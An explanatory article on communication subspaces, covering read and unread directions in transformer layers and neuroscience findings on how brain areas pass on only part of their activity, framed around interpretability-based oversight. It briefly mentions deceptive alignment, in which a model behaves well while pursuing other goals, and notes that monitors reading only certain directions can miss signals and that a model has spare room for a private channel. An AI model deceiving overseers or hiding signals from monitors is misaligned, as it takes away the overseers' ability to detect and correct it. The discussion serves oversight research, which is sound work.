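# Do network layers communicate through narrow subspaces, and what would that mean for oversight

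## Layers, channels and the parts of a signal that are not read

A communication subspace is a limited set of directions in one group of units' activity that predict or change the activity of another group. The groups may be brain areas or layers of an artificial neural network. Activity outside these directions can be strong and informative but have little or no effect on the receiving group. The term comes from neuroscience. Durham's news item for Carnegie Mellon University describes how researchers found that brain areas communicate through a bottleneck that lets only certain types of information through. Other researchers have since looked for similar channels in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

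This topic matters for AI safety because it bears on oversight, which means detecting and correcting unwanted behaviour using a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while pursuing other goals. An overseer who examines a model's internals needs to know where to look and whether the information there influences what the model does.

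### Activations and the residual stream

Each unit in a neural network holds a number, and the numbers in a layer at one moment form an activation. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for every unit. These vectors have 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is still a common test case, and 7,168 in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, according to Kimi's model card. A direction in the space is a pattern across units, such as "the first unit rises while the second falls by the same amount". Models sometimes encode a recognisable concept along such a direction rather than in any single unit.

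A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a standard layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.

These components do not hand their outputs directly to one another. Each adds its output to a running vector at its token position, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel. After layer L the stream holds

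stream(L) = embedding + attention(1) + MLP(1) + … + attention(L) + MLP(L),

where each term is the vector that the component added. The stream performs no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the consequence as a proposition: in a standard transformer, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

A component that adds a vector to the stream is a writer, and a later component that takes its input from the stream is a reader. Wang (2026) points out in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that one can split any reader's input exactly into the contributions of identifiable writers, because the stream is a plain sum. A contribution stays in the stream until a later component writes its negative, so a reader in layer 30 can use what a head wrote in layer 3.

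Space in the stream is still limited. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer transformer in which a typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and just as many neurons have yet to read from it. The model therefore has to represent their outputs in directions that partly overlap, which is called superposition.

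Some recent models depart from the plain sum. Kimi K3 uses a design called Attention Residuals, which, according to Kimi (2026), retrieves the outputs of earlier layers selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) gives the formula: the input to each block is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and the weights depend on the content of those outputs. DeepSeek's V4 uses a variant of hyper-connections, a design that carries several residual streams side by side. In such models, a write can reach different later readers at different strengths. Wang's measurements come from GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia, older families that keep the plain sum, so the figures may not carry over unchanged to these newer designs.

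### A sender with three units

Consider a sender with three units, whose activation is (x1, x2, x3), and a receiver that computes

y = x1 + x2.

For the activation (3, 2, 5), y is 5. Adding (1, −1, 0) gives (4, 1, 5), and y is still 5 because the rise in x1 cancels the fall in x2. Raising the third unit from 5 to 500 would not change y either.

The receiver here is a linear map. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions it can pass on, and this one has rank 1. Its read direction is (1, 1, 0), so a change along that direction alters y. Changes along (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) do not alter y, so these are unread directions. All the vectors that can be built by scaling and adding these two directions form a subspace called the null space of the map. Its dimension, the number of independent directions in it, is 2. The rank and the dimension of the null space always add up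 to the number of sender units, in this case 1 + 2 = 3.

Projection separates the part of an activation that the receiver reads from the part it does not. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to the vector. Projecting (3, 2, 5) onto the read direction gives (2.5, 2.5, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0.5, −0.5, 5). The receiver would output 5 for the projection alone and 0 for the remainder, although the remainder is longer.

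Now suppose x3 holds a warning flag that is 1 when a request is dangerous and 0 when it is not. An observer with access to all three units could decode the flag perfectly, even though it would never affect this receiver's output. The presence of information in a layer is therefore weak evidence that the next stage uses it, and Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone.

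The example also shows that a signal can be strong without having any influence. Suppose the three units vary independently, and x3 has ten times the standard deviation of x1 or x2. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so x3 accounts for 100/102 of the total variance, or about 98%. A method that ranks directions by variance would put x3 first, even though x3 carries no information about y.

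Prediction can also mislead. If x3 happened to rise and fall with x1 + x2 in the recorded data, a statistical fit could predict y from x3 very well, and only an experiment that changed x3 by itself would reveal that it has no effect. A direction that one receiver ignores may still affect another. A second receiver that computes z = x3 would respond to the flag, and in a transformer that receiver may be many layers later.

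### Unread directions in a real transformer

An attention head reads the residual stream through three maps. The query and key maps determine which tokens it draws information from, and the value map determines what information it moves. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) explains that in GPT-2 small, each map takes the stream's 768 dimensions down to 64. Each map therefore has rank at most 64 and leaves at least 704 dimensions unread. Even if the three maps read entirely different directions, the head would read only 192 dimensions and leave 576 unread. The attention score depends on the product of the query and key matrices, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the rank of this product also cannot exceed the width of the head.

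A single MLP neuron is narrower still, since it reads along one direction and writes along another. But a whole MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so together its neurons can read along every direction.

A map can also read some directions much more strongly than others, but its rank counts them all equally. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* therefore uses an effective rank, the smallest number of directions that hold a chosen share of the map's total squared strength. For example, a map with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 along three directions has rank 3. The squared strengths are 100, 1 and 0.01, so the strongest direction holds 99% of the total, and the effective rank at a 95% threshold is 1.

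Unlike the three-unit example, transformers usually normalise the stream before each component reads it, which involves dividing the vector by a measure of its size. A large change in an unread direction makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks everything the component does read. Barez and colleagues follow the common practice of treating this step as a simple rescaling and leaving it out of the equations. This is reasonable for small changes, but it means that calling a direction "unread" in a working model is an approximation.

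### Three meanings of "narrow"

Claims that network components communicate through narrow channels can mean quite different things, and they rest on different evidence.

The claim that layers communicate through narrow subspaces may be about one component that writes to the residual stream and one that reads from it, where the two share few dimensions. Merullo and colleagues examined pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small that were already known to interact, and found that some communicate through only one or two dimensions. Their evidence came from the heads' weight matrices and from experiments that removed or altered the shared directions and measured the effect on later heads. The result held for two of the three types of connection they tested. Such findings apply to particular pairs, and a whole layer could still use the entire stream, because each of its 12 heads can write to 64 dimensions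 and together these could fill all 768.

A different claim is that a whole layer passes on few dimensions. Researchers test this by keeping only part of a layer's output and measuring how well the model still predicts text. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports what share of the dimensions is needed to recover 99% of the performance lost when the output is deleted entirely. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of their dimensions, MLP outputs 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%, so the residual stream is hardly narrow by this measure. The paper suggests that attention outputs need fewer dimensions because the heads' subspaces overlap.

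*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives a different impression. It describes a trained transformer as operating in a fraction of its width, and in roughly the same fraction at every depth. It uses the spare room to add a private channel to an existing model, in which a new attention head writes along a randomly drawn direction and a new MLP unit in a later layer reads the same direction. The two results come from different methods, and a direction can matter slightly to the model's predictions and still be nearly free for other uses.

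The third claim is about how many directions are active at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary and finds that about 25 are meaningfully active at any given moment. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the full set of directions may still span the whole space. Similarly, if a three-unit sender has only one unit active at a time, each activation lies along one axis, but the activations together span all three dimensions. The study breaks down activations one by one, and its evidence does not identify any fixed set of unread directions.

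### Reading and changing an activation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the units and classifies the property as present when the sum passes a threshold. With weights of (0, 0, 1), a probe would detect the warning flag in x3 perfectly, whether or not any receiver used it.

Ablation removes part of an activation, often its projection onto a chosen direction, to test whether the output depends on that part. Removing x3 from (3, 2, 5) leaves y at 5, while removing the projection onto (1, 1, 0) reduces it to 0.

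Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation, usually at an adjustable strength, to push the model's behaviour one way. Adding 2 × (1, 1, 0) raises y by 4. Adding any multiple of (0, 0, 1) leaves y unchanged, so an overseer who found the warning flag with a probe and then steered along the same direction would have no effect on this receiver.

Patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run of the model. Suppose a second input produces the activation (7, 0, 1), for which y is 7. Its projection onto the read direction is (3.5, 3.5, 0). Replacing the matching part of (3, 2, 5) with this projection gives (4, 3, 5), which changes y from 5 to 7 and leaves x3 at 5. Replacing the unread part instead gives (6, −1, 1), and y stays at 5.

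An overseer who monitors only the directions that certain components are known to read might miss a sign of danger stored elsewhere, perhaps one that a later layer will use. Knowing these directions might also help to target probes and interventions. A probe restricted to them could track the information the model uses and ignore information that is merely correlated with it, and an intervention restricted to them could change one behaviour while disturbing less of the rest. However, Barez and colleagues warn that confirming a mechanism by experiment does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

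## Measuring the channel between two brain areas

The weight matrices of an attention head show which directions it reads. Neuroscientists have no such matrices for the connections between two brain areas, so they record from both areas at once and use the way the two groups of neurons vary together to estimate a map between them. They usually do this with reduced-rank regression, which is linear regression with the map limited to a chosen number of dimensions. João Semedo, Amin Zandvakili, Christian Machens, Byron Yu and Adam Kohn used it in the 2019 *Neuron* study that named the communication subspace. The numbers below come from Semedo's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain*, which is a longer account of the same work.

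### Fitting a map of limited rank

Suppose researchers count the spikes of p sender neurons and q receiver neurons in many short time windows. After subtracting each neuron's mean, they arrange the sender's counts in a matrix X, with one row per window and one column per neuron, and the receiver's counts in a matrix Y. The model is

Y ≈ XB,

where B has p rows and q columns. Each column of B holds the weights that turn the sender's activity into a prediction for one receiver neuron, so each column is a direction in the sender's activity space.

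Ordinary least squares gives the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors:

B_OLS = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

With 30 receiver neurons, this produces 30 directions. If they all lay in one plane, two dimensions of sender activity would be enough to predict every receiver neuron. But noise in the recordings tilts each estimated direction a little, so B_OLS almost always has the highest rank its size allows, whatever the rank of the true map.

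The next step therefore works on the predictions, Ŷ = XB_OLS. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in the receiver's space along which the predictions vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first m of these directions become the columns of a matrix V, and the reduced-rank estimate keeps only the part of the prediction that lies along them:

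B_RRR = B_OLS V Vᵀ.

This matrix has rank m. The m columns of B_OLS V are directions in the sender's space, which Semedo calls predictive dimensions. Neuroscientists use "private" for directions in that space that do not affect the map's output.

Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, explain why this recipe gives the best possible map of rank m. For any B, the squared error splits into two parts:

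‖Y − XB‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XB‖².

The first part does not depend on B, so the best map of rank m is the one whose predictions come closest to Ŷ. Keeping the top m principal components of Ŷ gives those predictions.

Researchers usually choose m by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the map on nine, measure how well it predicts the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. As m increases, performance on the test data rises as long as the extra dimensions capture something real, then levels off or falls once they mostly fit noise.

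### An example with two senders and two receivers

In a simple example, the sender has two independent units, x1 with variance 1 and x2 with variance 100. The receiver also has two units, and each equals x1 plus its own independent noise of variance 1. With plenty of data, least squares gives both receiver units a weight of 1 on x1 and 0 on x2, so the prediction in every window is (x1, x1). These predictions fall on one line, along the direction (1, 1), so one dimension reproduces them completely.

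The predictive dimension in the sender is the x1 axis. It holds 1/101 of the sender's variance, or about 1%, but it gives the best possible prediction from this sender, accounting for half of the variance of each receiver unit.

Principal component regression instead applies PCA to the sender, then predicts the receiver from the top components. Here PCA would pick x2 first, just as it would pick x3 in the earlier three-unit sender, and a regression on x2 alone would predict nothing. The method therefore needs two dimensions to match what reduced-rank regression does with one. It works well only when the sender's largest fluctuations also predict the receiver.

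Ranking directions by the size of their weights can also mislead. Wu and Pillow explain that a direction's contribution is the sender's variance along it multiplied by the square of the weight. Suppose the first receiver unit follows x1 with a weight of 1 and the second follows x2 with a weight of 0.5. Then x1 contributes 1² × 1 = 1 unit of predictable variance and x2 contributes 0.5² × 100 = 25, so a one-dimensional fit keeps x2 despite its smaller weight. If the sender hardly moved along a direction during the recording, the fit can therefore miss that direction even if the receiver would respond strongly to it.

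### Recordings from V1 and V2

Kohn's laboratory recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) and a second visual area (V2) of three anaesthetised macaques. Both areas are large, and they are densely connected in both directions. An array of 96 electrodes picked up 88 to 159 neurons (113 on average) in the output layers of V1. Movable electrodes picked up 24 to 37 neurons (29 on average) in the middle layers of V2, the main target of V1's output layers. The neurons in the two areas responded to overlapping parts of the visual field, so they were more likely to interact directly.

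A screen showed drifting striped patterns, called gratings, at eight orientations. Each orientation appeared 400 times, for 1.28 seconds each time. Semedo counted spikes in ten 100-millisecond windows per presentation. He treated each orientation in each of five recording sessions as a separate data set, which made 40 data sets of 4,000 windows each.

Semedo then subtracted the average response to the grating for every neuron and window, leaving the fluctuations from one presentation of the same image to the next. Without this step, two neurons that both respond to a grating would appear related even if neither influenced the other. When Semedo shuffled the presentations, pairing V1 activity from one with V2 activity from another, the accuracy of the V2 predictions fell to zero. The predictions therefore relied on fluctuations that the two areas shared during the same presentation.

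A low number of dimensions is hard to interpret without a comparison. Semedo therefore set aside some V1 neurons as a second target, matched them to the V2 neurons in number and firing rate, and used the remaining V1 neurons to predict both groups. The averages across the 40 data sets were as follows.

| Measure | Predicting V2 | Predicting held-out V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by the whole source population | 15.2% | 12.9% |
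| Predictive dimensions needed | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Dimensions of the target's own shared activity | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The source population predicted the two targets about equally well, so a weaker relation with V2 cannot explain why predicting V2 took fewer dimensions. V2 was also the more complex target. Semedo used factor analysis to count the dimensions of activity that neurons in each target shared, and V2 had more. Predicting the held-out V1 neurons took roughly as many dimensions as those neurons shared, so the relation was about as broad as it could be, whereas predicting V2 took fewer than half as many dimensions as its neurons shared.

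Semedo also tested whether each predictive dimension served just one well-predicted V2 neuron. When the three best-predicted V2 neurons were removed from each data set, the average number of predictive dimensions stayed at 2.2. Differences in how closely the neurons' parts of the visual field overlapped did not explain the result either. The statistical tests treated the 40 data sets as independent, although they came from only three animals. However, the difference in dimensions remained significant when Semedo averaged the data within each of the five sessions.

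### Dominant and predictive dimensions

In the example above, the predictive dimension was at right angles to the sender's largest fluctuations. To test whether this is also true in V1, Semedo used factor analysis to find the source neurons' dominant dimensions, those along which their shared activity varied most. Semedo then predicted each target from the first dominant dimension, from the first two, and so on, and compared the results with predictions from the same number of predictive dimensions.

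Dominant and predictive dimensions predicted the held-out V1 neurons almost equally well. For V2, matching the performance of the predictive dimensions nearly always took a larger number of dominant ones. The regression selects predictive dimensions for how well they predict the target, which gives them an advantage in both cases, so the evidence is that their advantage was larger for V2 than for V1. The largest shared fluctuations in V1 thus predicted other V1 neurons well but V2 less well. Similarly, the highest-variance directions in a transformer layer may not be the ones that best predict activity in later layers.

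Semedo also removed parts of the source activity. Activity along different directions can be correlated, so deleting one direction may leave traces of it in the others. Semedo therefore kept only the activity that was uncorrelated with the predictive dimensions. Removing all the V2 predictive dimensions reduced the prediction of V2 to zero, as expected, but the remaining activity still predicted the held-out V1 neurons at 31% of the original level. Removing the same number of dimensions, this time those that best predicted the held-out V1 neurons, reduced prediction to 6% of the original level for those neurons and 24% for V2. The two targets were thus related to partly different patterns in the same source neurons.

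The regression weights were spread broadly across the V1 neurons, so these patterns do not correspond to separate groups of cells. Yu told the Simons Foundation, in *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), that a communication subspace depends on how the connection weights are configured and can exist whether or not every neuron projects to the other area.

The mismatch between dominant and predictive dimensions did not appear under every condition. Between gratings, when the screen showed no stimulus, dominant dimensions predicted V2 activity about as well as predictive ones. The same was true when the V1 and V2 neurons responded to parts of the visual field further apart. In those recordings, the source predicted only 6% of V2's variance, and one dimension was enough for the prediction in 29 of 40 data sets.

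Wu and Pillow propose an index that expresses such comparisons as one number. They calculate the variance that the fitted map passes on, and then the largest and smallest amounts it could pass on if one rotated it relative to the sender's activity. The index is

(actual − smallest) / (largest − smallest),

so it runs from 0 to 1. In the two-unit example, the map passes on 2 units of variance, one to each receiver unit. Rotated to follow x2, it would pass on 200, while the smallest possible amount is 2. The index is therefore 0, which means that the map follows the sender's smallest fluctuations.

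### Why the number of dimensions is not fixed

The figure of 2.2 depends on a rule for choosing m. Semedo took the smallest number of dimensions whose performance was within one standard error of the best. This rule gives stable answers when the performance curve is nearly flat at the top, but it discards dimensions that contribute little.

Wu and Pillow reanalysed an example session from the same recordings, with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons, and chose the number of dimensions that gave the best performance on test data. Standard reduced-rank regression performed best with four. They then added a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights and so reduces the fitting of noise. It replaces the least-squares weights with

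B_ridge = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The remaining steps are the same. This version predicted better at every rank and kept improving up to seven dimensions. Semedo never found more than three for V2 in a single data set, although part of the gap may come from the smaller, matched groups of V2 neurons in that analysis.

A short recording can also make a channel look narrow. When Semedo used only 100 presentations per grating instead of 400, he found an average of one dimension for each target, and the difference between V2 and held-out V1 disappeared. The difference grew as he added presentations. Recording fewer neurons can have the same effect. In two awake monkeys that were judging the orientation of gratings, Semedo needed an average of 0.66 dimensions to predict V4, another visual area, and 1.04 to predict held-out V1 neurons.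 An average below one means that some fits retained no dimensions. These recordings had fewer neurons than the V1–V2 recordings, and when Semedo cut the V1–V2 data down to similar sizes, the averages fell to 1.16 for V2 and 1.44 for held-out V1.

*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* describes a mathematical model of the visual cortex that reproduces the finding that fewer dimensions relate activity between areas than within V1. In the model, as in the recordings, the number of dimensions depends on how many neurons are sampled, so Semedo does not present 2.2 as the true width of the channel. The comparison with V1 is the firmer finding, and it held in both anaesthetised and awake animals.

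Wu and Pillow point out that communication could be low-dimensional for each stimulus but high-dimensional across all of them, if each stimulus used different dimensions. Fitting each grating separately would miss this. Semedo tested for it by fitting one map to all eight gratings in a session. Predicting V2 activity then took 5.2 dimensions on average, more than twice as many as in the separate fits, while V2's own activity had 9.6. Predicting held-out V1 activity took 9.7 dimensions, and that activity itself had 9.1. The V2 channel was therefore wider than the separate fits suggested, but still narrow compared with V2's own activity and with the V1 prediction. A subspace fitted to one grating also retained about 75% of the achievable performance when Semedo applied it to a grating at right angles, so the dimensions changed only moderately between stimuli.

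Like the effective rank of an attention head's map, the participation ratio takes the strength of each dimension into account. Wu and Pillow define it as

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the predictions along one of their principal components. For example, suppose a map has ten dimensions, two of which share 95% of the predicted variance equally while the other eight share the rest equally. Its rank is 10 and its participation ratio is about 2.2.

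### From shared fluctuations to transmission

In 100-millisecond windows, fluctuations in V2 are statistically related to a few patterns of fluctuation in V1, fewer than the patterns that relate V1 neurons to one another. V1 may also transmit signals that the analysis could not detect.

Semedo first subtracted the average response to the image. Wu and Pillow see no single correct choice about whether to do this, since it also removes any stimulus information that V1 passes to V2. To check how much the subtraction mattered, Semedo used the subspace found from the remaining fluctuations to predict the full activity, including the stimulus response. This subspace performed 85% as well as one fitted to the full activity, compared with 16% for random subspaces of the same size. So for these gratings, the stimulus response and the fluctuations were related across the two areas along largely the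 same dimensions.

A linear fit might also miss nonlinear relations. Semedo looked for these with a method that detects any kind of statistical dependence. The method found nonlinear relations between V1 and V2, but they lay within the subspace that the linear fit had already identified.

The most serious gap is the 85% of V2's variance that the recorded V1 neurons did not predict. Some of it may be random variation in V2's own firing, and some may depend on V1 neurons that the electrodes missed. Semedo simulated a receiver with no noise, driven entirely by 1,000 source neurons. Recordings from 100 of those neurons could predict only 19% of the receiver's variance. With 5,000 source neurons, the figure fell to 11%. Low predictability is therefore compatible with a lot of transmission from neurons that were not recorded.

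The relation also does not show that V1 caused the activity in V2. Wu and Pillow consider the term "communication subspace" misleading for this reason. A third area could drive both V1 and V2, or signals could travel from V2 back to V1, and the regression could find a subspace in either case. Semedo's timing analysis suggests that the direction of influence changes. Shortly after a grating appeared, the correlation between the areas was strongest when V1 led V2 by about 2 milliseconds. In the intervals between gratings, V2 tended to lead. Spike counts over 100 milliseconds cannot distinguish these cases. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, a 2026 survey by Kong, Deng and colleagues, still lists causal links and the direction of communication among the field's open challenges. The conference abstract *Dissecting the Contribution of Corticocortical Projections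 to Shared Cortical Variability* notes that it also remains unclear whether shared fluctuations reflect direct projections.

Testing for causation requires an intervention. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) briefly silenced one of two visual areas in mice, V1 or the higher area LM, while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, and the set of affected neurons changed within a tenth of a second. A single subspace fitted to a second of activity would average over these changes.

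## What brain areas do with activity they do not pass on

Motor cortex is a well-studied example of a brain area that does not pass on all its activity. Its neurons project to the spinal cord, which drives the muscles. The neurons' firing changes while an animal waits to move, but the muscles barely respond. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that the changes in different neurons cancel out at the muscles. Until then, the standard explanation was that the waiting activity was a command too weak to set off a movement, as Lebedev (2017) recalls in a commentary with the same title.

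### Preparing a movement without making it

Suppose a muscle follows the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and both neurons fire at 20 spikes per second at rest. The rates change to 26 and 14 while the animal prepares to reach left, and to 14 and 26 while it prepares to reach right. The sum stays at 40, so the muscle gets the same drive as at rest, but the individual rates differ depending on which reach is coming. Rates of 30 and 22 would raise the sum to 52 and start a movement. Neuroscientists call patterns that change the output "output-potent" and patterns that cancel "output-null". These are the read and unread directions of the map from cortex to muscle.

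Kaufman and colleagues recorded from primary motor cortex and from dorsal premotor cortex, a neighbouring area involved in planning movements, while monkeys made straight and curved reaches. On each trial a monkey saw the target but had to hold still until a signal told it to go. The analysis treats the muscles as a linear readout of the cortex:

muscle activity = W × cortical activity + constant.

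The null space of W contains the output-null patterns. Kaufman and colleagues found that the changes in firing during preparation cancelled at the muscle readout, whereas a weak movement command would lie mostly along the directions that W passes on. They also found evidence of the same mechanism between premotor and primary motor cortex, where it largely explained why preparatory activity is weaker in primary motor cortex.

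Researchers can express such results as a ratio of unread to read activity. If preparation changed the two rates above by +6 and −5, the squared length of the change would be 60.5 along the unread direction and 0.5 along the read direction, a ratio of 121. Such ratios are harder to interpret when there are many dimensions. In *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, Thivierge and Pilzak (2022) simulated pairs of areas in which they had set the share of unread patterns, and found that a simple ratio gave a distorted estimate of that share. Part of the distortion arises because the ratio grows faster than the share. It is 3 when 75 of 100 patterns are unread and 9 when 90 are. They derived a correction, but with only ten neurons the error stayed large however long the simulated recording lasted.

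The cancellation account may not hold everywhere. Lebedev argues that it appears to contradict some earlier results from motor cortex. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) studied a frontal area that controls smooth tracking eye movements. They found that changes in its firing during preparation predicted the movement that followed, and they take this as evidence against the null-space explanation. They propose that this area sets how strongly visual motion drives the eyes. Its output could then rise during preparation without moving the eyes, because there is not yet any visual motion to amplify.

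Keeping activity in the null space may also take active control. In the circuit model of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity optimised only for the coming movement initially leaves the null space by enough to make the hand drift. Adding a penalty for premature movement prevents this, but only if the circuit uses feedback to correct its activity as it goes.

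*Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* concludes that preparatory activity sets the starting state from which the motor commands develop, so activity that does not reach the muscles at one moment can determine what they receive at the next. The study also gives evidence against the idea that this activity holds the movement back. When monkeys chose for themselves when to reach, preparatory activity grew and was strongest just before the movement, whereas activity that held the movement back should have weakened. In fast, almost automatic reaches, the same preparatory patterns still came first, by a few tens of milliseconds.

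All these studies of natural movement have to estimate the map from neural activity to the muscles, but in a brain–computer interface the experimenter chooses the map. *Constraints on neural redundancy* describes experiments in which the firing of tens of neurons set the velocity of a cursor on a screen. The velocity has two components, so the interface reads only two dimensions of the activity. Activity in the unread dimensions was coupled to activity in the read ones, at least over the hundreds of trials after the experimenters switched to a new map. These results are evidence against the ideas that unread activity varies freely or settles wherever firing takes the least energy. The unread dimensions were therefore not free storage space, and an observer could learn something about the activity in them from the read dimensions alone.

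### How the same connections can pass on different things

Connections between neurons do not change much within milliseconds, but the information an animal acts on can change almost at once. Yu suggested to the Simons Foundation that a sender might have a different communication subspace for each of its targets. An area that represents both the colour and the motion of an object could then send colour to one place and motion to another by producing the right patterns.

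Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022), in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas*, asked whether signals travelling up and down the visual hierarchy use the same patterns of activity. They reanalysed the V1–V2 recordings from anaesthetised monkeys and added V1–V4 recordings from two awake monkeys. Their method, canonical correlation analysis, weights the neurons in each area so that the two weighted sums of activity correlate as strongly as possible. Unlike reduced-rank regression, it treats both areas alike, so it is suited to comparing times when V1 leads with times when V1 follows.

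Semedo and colleagues fitted the patterns to activity just after a grating appeared, when V1 led. They then measured how much correlation these patterns captured later, as a share of what patterns fitted to the later activity captured. Between V1 and V2, the share was 0.56 midway through the grating and 0.36 once the screen was blank, when V2 tended to lead. Between V1 and V4, it had already fallen to 0.27 by the second part of a much shorter presentation. Patterns fitted late in the V1–V2 presentations had a share of 0.94 when tested on the middle period, so unreliable fits alone do not explain the low figures. The same neurons took part in the early and later periods, but in different combinations.

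The evidence that these combinations carry feedforward and feedback signals is weaker. Semedo and colleagues took the total correlation at delays where V1 led, subtracted the total where V2 led, and divided the difference by the sum of the two. For the blank screen between V1–V2 presentations, the result was −0.04, so about 52% of the total was at delays where V2 led and 48% at delays where V1 led. Feedback was therefore only slightly stronger than feedforward in the period described as "feedback-dominated".

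The V2-leading correlations also had no sharp peak in time, and they remained when the two groups of neurons responded to different parts of the visual field. Semedo and colleagues accept that these correlations could reflect longer routes from V2 to V1, or input that both areas receive from somewhere more distant. There is stronger evidence that the V1-leading signal reflects a direct connection. Its short delay matches the conduction time between the areas, and it disappeared when the two groups responded to different parts of the visual field.

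#### Attention

Attention could widen a channel, change its directions or make better use of its existing ones. *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace* (Srinath, Ruff and Cohen, 2021) compared these possibilities using recordings from MT, a visual area that responds to motion, and the superior colliculus, which helps direct eye movements. Two monkeys watched a pair of flashing patterns and earned a reward for looking at the one that changed direction. A cue indicated which pattern was more likely to change. The monkeys detected 76.5% of medium-difficulty changes at the cued location and 51.8% elsewhere.

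The recorded neurons in both areas responded to one of the two locations. Srinath and colleagues compared the neurons' responses to identical stimuli when the monkey attended to that location and when it attended to the other. The comparison covered 15 sessions, with about 20 units in each area per session.

| Prediction | Dimensions, attending to the neurons' location | Dimensions, attending elsewhere | Effect of attention on accuracy |
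|---|---|---|---|
| MT to colliculus | 1.8 | 1.75 | Improved |
| Colliculus to MT | 1.6 | 1.55 | Improved |
| Within MT | 3.67 | 3.74 | No significant change |
| Within colliculus | 4.0 | 3.9 | No significant change |

The paper's title goes further than these results, which show that the number of dimensions stayed the same. That does not mean that the directions did. When Srinath and colleagues applied a map fitted in one attention condition to the other, predictions between the areas became less accurate, while predictions within each area stayed almost as accurate. They suggest that the true relation between the areas could be fixed but curved. The best straight line through a curve depends on which part of it the data cover, so attention could change the linear fit just by moving the activity to another part of the curve.

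Prediction between the two areas could also improve without better transmission. Attention may drift from moment to moment, and if the same drifting signal reached both areas, each would become easier to predict from the other, even if neither sent the other anything. The improvement in both directions is as consistent with this explanation as with better communication.

Two circuit models reproduce the main pattern. In *Distributed and dynamical communication*, attention improves prediction between a sensory and an association area, and a linear fit restricted to three dimensions still reaches 98.4% of the accuracy of an unrestricted one. In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, stronger feedback from V2 to V1 improves prediction between the two areas without changing the number of dimensions. The same theory implies that prediction within an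 area should get worse. This did not happen in MT or the colliculus, but the theory was built for a different pair of areas.

#### Selecting one feature and not another

*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) studied rats that heard a sound with a high or low pitch and a burst of noise from the left or right. In some blocks of trials, the rats had to use the pitch to decide whether to lick for a reward, and in others they had to use the location of the noise.

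Neurons in the primary auditory cortex represented both features in both kinds of block. Barbosa and colleagues trained a decoder on a feature when it was irrelevant, and it also worked when the feature was relevant, so part of the code stayed the same. A decoder trained on the relevant feature did much worse when that feature became irrelevant. They concluded that relevance adds activity along an extra direction, which they call the selection axis. In the prefrontal cortex, they found only the relevant feature.

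To find a mechanism, they trained a small recurrent network on a similar task and limited its connection matrix to rank 1. Such a matrix is the product of two vectors,

W = m nᵀ,

so for any activity r the recurrent input is m multiplied by the single number nᵀr. The trained network needed at least three populations of neurons. One responded strongly in the first context, another in the second, and the rest did not change with context. A signal about the context pushed neurons onto a flatter part of their response curve, where the same sound changed their firing less. In other words, it lowered their gain.

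Changing the gains of neural populations can control what one area passes to another, even if the connection between them stays fixed. Suppose the connection passes on the sum of two populations' responses, one driven by pitch and the other by location. With gains of 1 for pitch and 0.1 for location, the sum mostly reflects pitch. If the gains swap, it mostly reflects location. Barbosa and colleagues built a two-area network that works this way. Input from the model's prefrontal area controls the gains in its auditory area, so that the relevant feature enters the communication subspace while the irrelevant one stays in a private subspace.

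The single-area network also predicts that each of the two context-dependent populations fires less before the sound in the context it prefers. The auditory recordings contained populations with a matching structure. But each recording came from either the auditory or the prefrontal cortex, so the evidence that one area controls what the other sends comes only from the model.

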